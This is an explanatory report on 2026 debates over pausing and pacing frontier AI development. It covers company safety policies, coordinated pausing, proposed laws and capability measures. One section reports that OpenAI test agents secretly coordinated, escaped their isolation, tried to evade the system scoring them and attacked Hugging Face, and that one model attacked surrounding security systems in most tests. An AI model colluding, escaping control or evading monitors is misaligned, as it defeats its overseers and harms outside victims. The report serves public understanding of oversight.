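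Anthropic's main reason was the race between developers. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This situation is the top right cell of the table of two developers, where A holds back and B races. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

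In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

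On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out, and that ruling it out depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a model had crossed that threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. The new policy has only a higher threshold, which a model would cross if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

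Anthropic also doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which had judged in a report that security against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but found that governments cared more about competitiveness and growth.

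Williams and Freund mention another justification for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic had already weakened its promise before 2026. In the first version, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in 2024, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

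#### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's new policy contains two promises to delay, both limited to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

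Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Pausing would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also the one that most worries people who fear a race to the bottom. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not assure competitors that it will.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need.

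#### Criticism and defence

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model whose risks it considered unacceptable. They also argued that a pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning because it would have cost the company a lot, and that a report describing the risk as too high and then justifying going ahead would not alarm people in the same way. They feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding new reporting.

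They nevertheless came to prefer the new policy. If Anthropic had kept its promise, it could have either fallen behind or used the footnote, and using the footnote would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. They thought it better to drop the promise openly. That judgment depends heavily on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If there was a fair chance that it would have paused, the change gave up a real protection in exchange for candour.

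Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, had hoped in 2023 that companies would commit in advance to pausing under stated conditions. His change of position shows how hard an early supporter of such commitments found it to keep them, though it does not show that they cannot work.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 began with a test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, for which OpenAI had reduced some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI meant to keep the test's agents, about 1,200 in all, isolated from one another. According to Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, they found a way to communicate, broke out together and tried to evade the automated system that was scoring them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training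 for two weeks*, lists four other services as victims.

Hugging Face detected an intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21 and brought in outside reviewers, including the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had first described a single system that went astray in pursuit of a good test result, but the reviewers found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

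OpenAI's technical report showed that, before the attack, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the agents had been working together for months before the attack. The company had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every test or training run in which models could use tools.

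Hugging Face, an outside company, noticed what the developer had missed, as supporters of competitive accountability would expect. But it was a victim of the attack, not an inspector, and could act only after the attack had begun.

#### Was the model "critical"?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, important systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

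Several critics told Nolan that the agents seemed to have met this standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have adequate safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought the models met the standard on a plain reading of the framework. But he thought OpenAI could argue that the flaws the agents exploited might not have covered "all severity levels", for instance if none of them gave deep control over a computer's operating system.

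OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question. On August 7 it said it had rated earlier models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It did not separately discuss the other, a more capable, unreleased model.

The two sides had already argued over a similar issue in February. Critics accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the protections against misalignment that a High rating required. OpenAI replied that the protections were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. In both disputes, the company itself interpreted the rule that could have required it to stop.

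#### What OpenAI stopped

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided case by case what else could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety.

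### Astra and the meaning of "halt development"

A few weeks later OpenAI had to apply its pause clause to another model, Astra, which was still in development and had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On August 7 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

OpenAI paused the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, while some training and testing of the model continued under the new rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development, as the framework required. Read strictly, "halt further development" might mean stopping all training of Astra.

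This interpretation is reasonable because researchers cannot study a model's faults or test its safeguards without running it, and OpenAI moved safety work into the more secure systems first. But it also allows the company to satisfy a promise to halt while continuing to improve the model.

On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra activities were still on hold, along with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, employees were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This kind of pause is much smaller than the one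 in the framework, but it has a clearer trigger and a deadline.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was indeed Critical, its first model to receive that rating, and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly said that Astra was definitely Critical while its safeguards were inadequate, which is the situation the clause was written for.

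OpenAI had some evidence for going ahead. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, did so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test, decided what result was good enough and chose when to resume, although it had promised to let government agencies and some safety organisations test the model too.

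This episode weakens the view that competition prevents a company from pausing, because OpenAI accepted delays to important research without any agreement from its rivals. However, the delays were short, with less than six weeks between its disclosure of the Hugging Face incident and the restart of its largest training run. It is also hard to tell how much the framework contributed, because OpenAI's agents had just attacked outsiders, which gave it other reasons to be careful.

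OpenAI plans to revise the framework, partly to cover the risks of training and testing as well as release. Because the company writes its own framework, it could use the revision to make the pause clause clearer or easier to satisfy. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company has also divided that team's work among existing groups, leaving no single team with an overall view.

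### Coordinated pausing

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating slowdowns "across labs and across countries". Alaga and Schuett had proposed one such tool in *Coordinated pausing* in September 2023, a scheme in which all companies would stop similar work if one of them got a dangerous result.

The scheme has five steps. Developers, or outsiders working with them, first test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails these tests, its developer stops training it. Other developers are then told of the failure and pause work on similar models. During the pause, researchers isolate the failed model, study why it failed and try to make it safer. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

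During a pause, developers would halt training, hold back releases of similar models, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing research that might help others to build them. They could not restrict access to a model that anyone can download, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to let the public download their most advanced models.

They describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop:

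- Each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
- Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Alaga and Schuett cite a pre-2026 survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. There was little support for having developers examine one another's work.

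#### The problem of competition law

Laws against cartels make it risky for AI companies to agree to pause together. In the United States and the European Union, competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, because customers would have less choice or pay more. A pact to stop training models and delay their release could look like such an agreement. The companies would also have to share information about unreleased products, which competition authorities tend to distrust.

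A concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition was the danger. A court might be more willing to allow a short pause that follows a failed test and covers only similar models, but companies would have to sign the agreement before they knew whether a court would allow it.

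The first version, in which companies respond separately to public pressure, avoids most of this risk because the companies have made no agreement, but it also binds them least. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could avoid some of the legal problems of a direct pact. A shared auditor could report a failed test to the other companies without the companies exchanging details of their models. But if every company's contract with the auditor contains the same promise to stop, a court might still treat the contracts together as an agreement between competitors.

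A legal duty to pause would largely solve the problem, because the companies would be obeying the state, but few such duties exist. Perez examined forty laws and other instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. He focuses mainly on systems already in use, so the rules for stopping development are probably even more limited.

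#### What a joint promise would change

Coordinated pausing addresses Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise. If every serious competitor stops too, a developer that finds a danger does not fall behind them by pausing, and it has less reason to hide a bad result. Both advantages shrink if an important developer stays outside the scheme or can argue that its own models are not similar to the one that failed.

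However, the scheme could discourage rivals from exposing one another, because a company that proved a competitor's model dangerous would also have to pause its own similar models. If only the careless developer had to stop, the company that exposed it would gain customers. A joint pause therefore weakens the motive that competitive accountability depends on, but makes it safer to admit a problem.

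Companies would still have to agree on what counts as a failed test. Alaga and Schuett leave open both the level of danger that should trigger a pause and the definition of a similar model. Anthropic could not determine whether its models had crossed a biological threshold, and OpenAI and its critics disagreed about two sentences on cybersecurity. In a joint scheme, such a dispute would involve several companies, all of which would lose money if they had to pause. An auditor or a regulator could decide for them, perhaps with evidence from evaluators working inside the companies, but public pressure or a simple pact would leave developers to judge themselves.

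Tests can also be dangerous themselves. Coordinated pausing begins when a developer learns that a model has failed, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI took four days to discover that they were responsible. A pause triggered by test results would have come too late to prevent the attack. Preventing it would have required secure test environments and someone watching the agents while they worked.

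## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development on its own, and in June it asked for a way to pause together with its rivals. By the end of November its chief executive had turned that request into draft principles for a law, although by then he wanted to pace development rather than pause it.

### Anthropic's call in June

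Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or even pausing AI development to give society time to catch up. Scientific American said the company gave few specifics. Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part, and cited the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. In the best known of these, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and allowed each other's inspectors to observe. AI development would be harder to monitor because several private companies, rather than two governments, train frontier models, and training runs are much harder to detect than missiles, which can be counted.

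In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Council on Foreign Relations agreed that Anthropic was right to issue a warning but thought the company had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling the technology.

### The employees' statement in July

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories. They include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Google's vice president for AI safety, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a smaller developer.

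The signatories asked only that the US government back an international effort to create the technical and political tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down now, propose a speed, or say what should trigger a slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. According to Nolan, experts think the companies want a neutral, government-backed referee who could confirm that a slowdown was real and hold everyone to the same rules at once.

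This modest request drew signatures from people with quite different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish that coordination might be needed, and wanted companies to start designing it before the government got involved. The long list of names is good evidence that people inside the industry are worried about how fast it is moving, though only weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

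### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published a more definite plan on September 12. He had changed his mind about the pace of development for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with stronger models. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

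His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that outsiders can confirm whether it is keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected legal obstacles to some of this coordination and wanted governments to help.
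3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei described several levels of ambition for the third step, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). Governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei nevertheless thought each side would lose little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter an attack.

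Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would use them too. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also agreed within hours, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented.

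### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to make such steps compulsory. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it rests on five principles:

1. Developers assess a model's risks every time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The assessment covers alignment, monitoring and security, and developers must disclose serious incidents.
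2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators judge from the inside whether a company's precautions are adequate and work as described.
4. A waiting period keeps a new frontier model from immediately helping to build more capable ones.
5. The government can block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

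Officials could stop a developer from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. This matters because a model can speed up research or do damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face, before any customer has access to it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Amodei also wants to keep other forms of accountability. In passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Under his plan, a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm if it had failed to take reasonable care. The plan therefore combines inspection and lawsuits with a limit on the speed of AI development.

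### The speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, developers have for years used AI for routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data or making calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, each model would build its successor, and no person would intervene or understand the work. Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. A law has to set its limit between these extremes.

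*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposed rule for delaying the use of new models in AI development. A developer that has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Its researchers could keep using the models they already had, and a qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

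The rule sets a waiting period but no test that the model must pass; the checks would come from Amodei's other principles. Before using the model internally, the company would have to assess whether it was aligned, open to monitoring by staff and secure against theft. Government or licensed testers would examine it, and embedded evaluators would judge whether the company's precautions worked. The wait would give them all some time before the model began to shape its successor. The evaluators would report their findings, but the government would have the power to block a model.

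Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait has a greater effect as progress speeds up. If a developer produces a clearly better model once a year, a 60-day wait keeps its researchers from using the newest one for about a sixth of the time. If it produces one every month, they always work with a model two generations old.

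Two parts of the rule would be hard to apply. A developer could make many small improvements and argue that none of them was significant. Officials would also have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, although a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may do both.

#### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, though safety and security staff may use it. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic describes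 these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands. Amodei says that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may extend it. The table of two developers would also predict the gap, because a law would delay every American developer equally, while a promise by Anthropic delays only Anthropic.

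### How much time a wait would buy

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, and several researchers have estimated how much of that time his proposals would provide. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a different policy, under which developers would disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and cap the share that goes to making models more capable.

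| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
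| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because several generations of models each have to wait. The total delay is still not much longer because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Postponing a single training run delays superintelligence even less, since the rest of the company's research continues.

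These estimates are not independent, because they all come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, and the delays depend on how fast AI accelerates research in that model. In Gan's scenario, which uses other assumptions, a common cap on research computing gained 51 months rather than 12. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact figures. A cap is also easier to audit, whatever the forecast, because measuring computing power is easier than judging whether a new model is "significantly" better.

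The estimates may overstate the effect of the 60- to 90-day wait, because Lifland assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which Amodei's wording does not require. They may also understate what the proposal could do, because Amodei offered 60 to 90 days only as a starting point. A one-year wait would have a much larger effect, but an agency would have to be willing to impose it over the objections of companies and perhaps the White House.

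### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Since February, however, its policy has promised a delay in only two narrow situations.

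Some people outside the companies share his preference. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting progress and then resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing lets a government go faster when it is comfortable with security and slower when it is not. But he complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice, so opponents attack things that supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. Amodei's waiting period, published twelve days later, partly addresses this complaint.

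Advocates of a full stop think pacing would not make AI development safe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after seeing the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have been fairer. He thinks the only safe course is to stop the car.

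The comparison works if developers cannot tell where the edge is, no matter how slowly they go. Amodei thinks they can learn more about it on the way, because researchers can study how alignment goes wrong in today's models. If he is right, slowing down gives people time to see what is ahead, but a few weeks is very little for research that has to change how companies train their models.

Lifland goes further than Häggström's metaphor and proposes a sequence of steps. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than Amodei's extra year or two.

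### The objection about China

President Trump could help turn pacing into law, but he has dismissed calls to regulate AI, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. ABC News lists his resistance among the obstacles to slowing down and says the White House does not want the country to lose its edge over China. Parekh sums up the reaction to the September essay as "Washington called it a hoax". Stanton expects Democrats to try to pass a law after they take control of Congress in January 2027, though Trump may not welcome it.

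The objection is serious because the American lead is small. Amodei believes that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would use up about four months, or between a third and two thirds of the lead. The United States would still be ahead after one such wait, as long as China did not speed up. Two extra years would eliminate the lead, as would one if the lead is closer to six months.

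Amodei's goals therefore conflict unless something else holds China back. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports tighter export controls, which would make advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to get. If the controls widened the American lead, the United States could slow down for longer. But the controls might also make China less willing to sign an agreement, and Lifland thinks the lead is far too short without one.

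An agreement that bound both countries would remove most of this difficulty. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that by December 7 Amodei was saying he would support a pause on frontier development if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, but warned against delays by the United States alone. This is close to his answer at Davos in January. It suggests that the fear of losing to China matters more to him than his other objections to a pause, since a global freeze would still postpone the benefits of AI and he would still believe that people could build it safely.

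The condition is very hard to meet because nobody has yet shown how the two governments would verify a freeze. On a smaller matter, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would help each country find out about accidents, but it would not require either to slow down.

### The charge of self-interest

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a business shapes rules to benefit itself at its competitors' expense. *What's Happening Now*, a web page on the pause debate, quotes Sacks mocking Anthropic after the June call for comparing AI to nuclear weapons and warning that self-improving systems could end humanity, while planning to "race ahead anyway".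 Amodei has acknowledged that his support for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture.

A speed limit could help the leading companies. It would make it harder for one of them to pull far ahead of the others, and a new competitor would face mandatory testing and resident evaluators as soon as it reached the frontier. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the wish to slow down may be sincere, but points out that slowing down would also be strategically useful, because it would give the leading labs time to close gaps that rapid advances in their models have opened.

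Some details of the plan fit the accusation poorly. The law would exempt small developers below the frontier. A business trying to capture its regulator would probably want a broad federal ban on state rules and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, but Amodei opposes both. Anthropic has also delayed its own model and held back releases. It may still be acting out of self-interest, since a company with a strong position can gain from rules that also burden it. But even if the accusation is true, AI may still be improving too fast to control. Anthropic's competitors have said that it is, and so have researchers who want Anthropic to stop.

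### How OpenAI and Anthropic would measure the pace

A shared limit on AI development requires a common way to measure progress. In September, Anthropic published three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They track the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor figures like these.

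On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct fragment a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

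OpenAI measures this loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Models began solving open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, and Pachocki expects the next jump in ability at 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, these figures mean that a model typically gives the correct fragment a probability of about 37, 47 and 50 percent.

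The pace has changed sharply, though the differences look small. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also favoured limits on how capable superintelligence becomes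 relative to people. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what they called a real competitive cost.

#### Anthropic's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, but he thought loss had three serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

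A limit on loss misses what a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

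Developers could also avoid the limit by making a model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that this model would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, and harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

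Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models more likely to be misaligned without making them less capable.

Pachocki had already conceded some of this, and Larsen and colleagues list four problems that he named himself: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss is only loosely related to the tests people act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a model that scores 0.76 on one company's code may score 0.70 on another's. A common test would help, but every developer would have to keep it out of its training data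 and let someone check that it had.

#### Where a slowdown would start

Both companies want shared measures, have published sensitive data, and think that AI should not improve itself without human oversight. They differ on what should trigger a slowdown. Pachocki would set a capability level that developers must not pass until they can monitor their models better. Amodei would start a waiting period whenever a developer produced a significantly stronger model, whatever its capability level. Kaplan would track loss, a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work with the waiting period. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported that, as of December 8, the two companies still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down.

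The approaches could complement each other. A wait slows every step, but a patient developer could still build a system that nobody can control. A ceiling would stop development at a set point, but it has no effect until a model reaches that point, which at the present rate could happen within months of the companies setting the ceiling.

They also differ on who should check. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside verification. Kaplan wants embedded evaluators and independent testers, and thinks scrutiny by regulators might discourage manipulation. With Astra, OpenAI itself decided what its promise to halt required. If each developer also measured its own loss on its own code, its rivals could not know whether it had reached the limit.

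## Stops ordered or requested by the US government in 2026

While AI companies discussed how to slow down together, the US government acted to stop some of their work. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models for more than two weeks. Later that year it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research that might break encryption. Both actions were far narrower than a moratorium on AI development, but they give some evidence of how a government might impose one.

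### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

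The department used export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain sensitive goods or technology abroad. Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Officials could therefore restrict what Anthropic did in its own offices without a new AI law.

Americans were formally still allowed to use the models. Anthropic cut everyone off, probably because it had no quick way to check each customer's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls for checking nationality.

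The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. RANE reports that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. According to Noqta, a technology site citing Axios, the administration had already tried and failed to block the model's public release. If so, officials apparently could not stop an American company from releasing a model, but achieved much the same result by restricting foreigners' access to it.

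Amazon's warning looks like competitive accountability, because Amazon builds its own AI models and reported a fault in another developer's model to someone who could act on it. But Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it stood to lose as well as gain from the suspension.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after a review during which Anthropic worked with the government (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Customers began to regain access on July 1.

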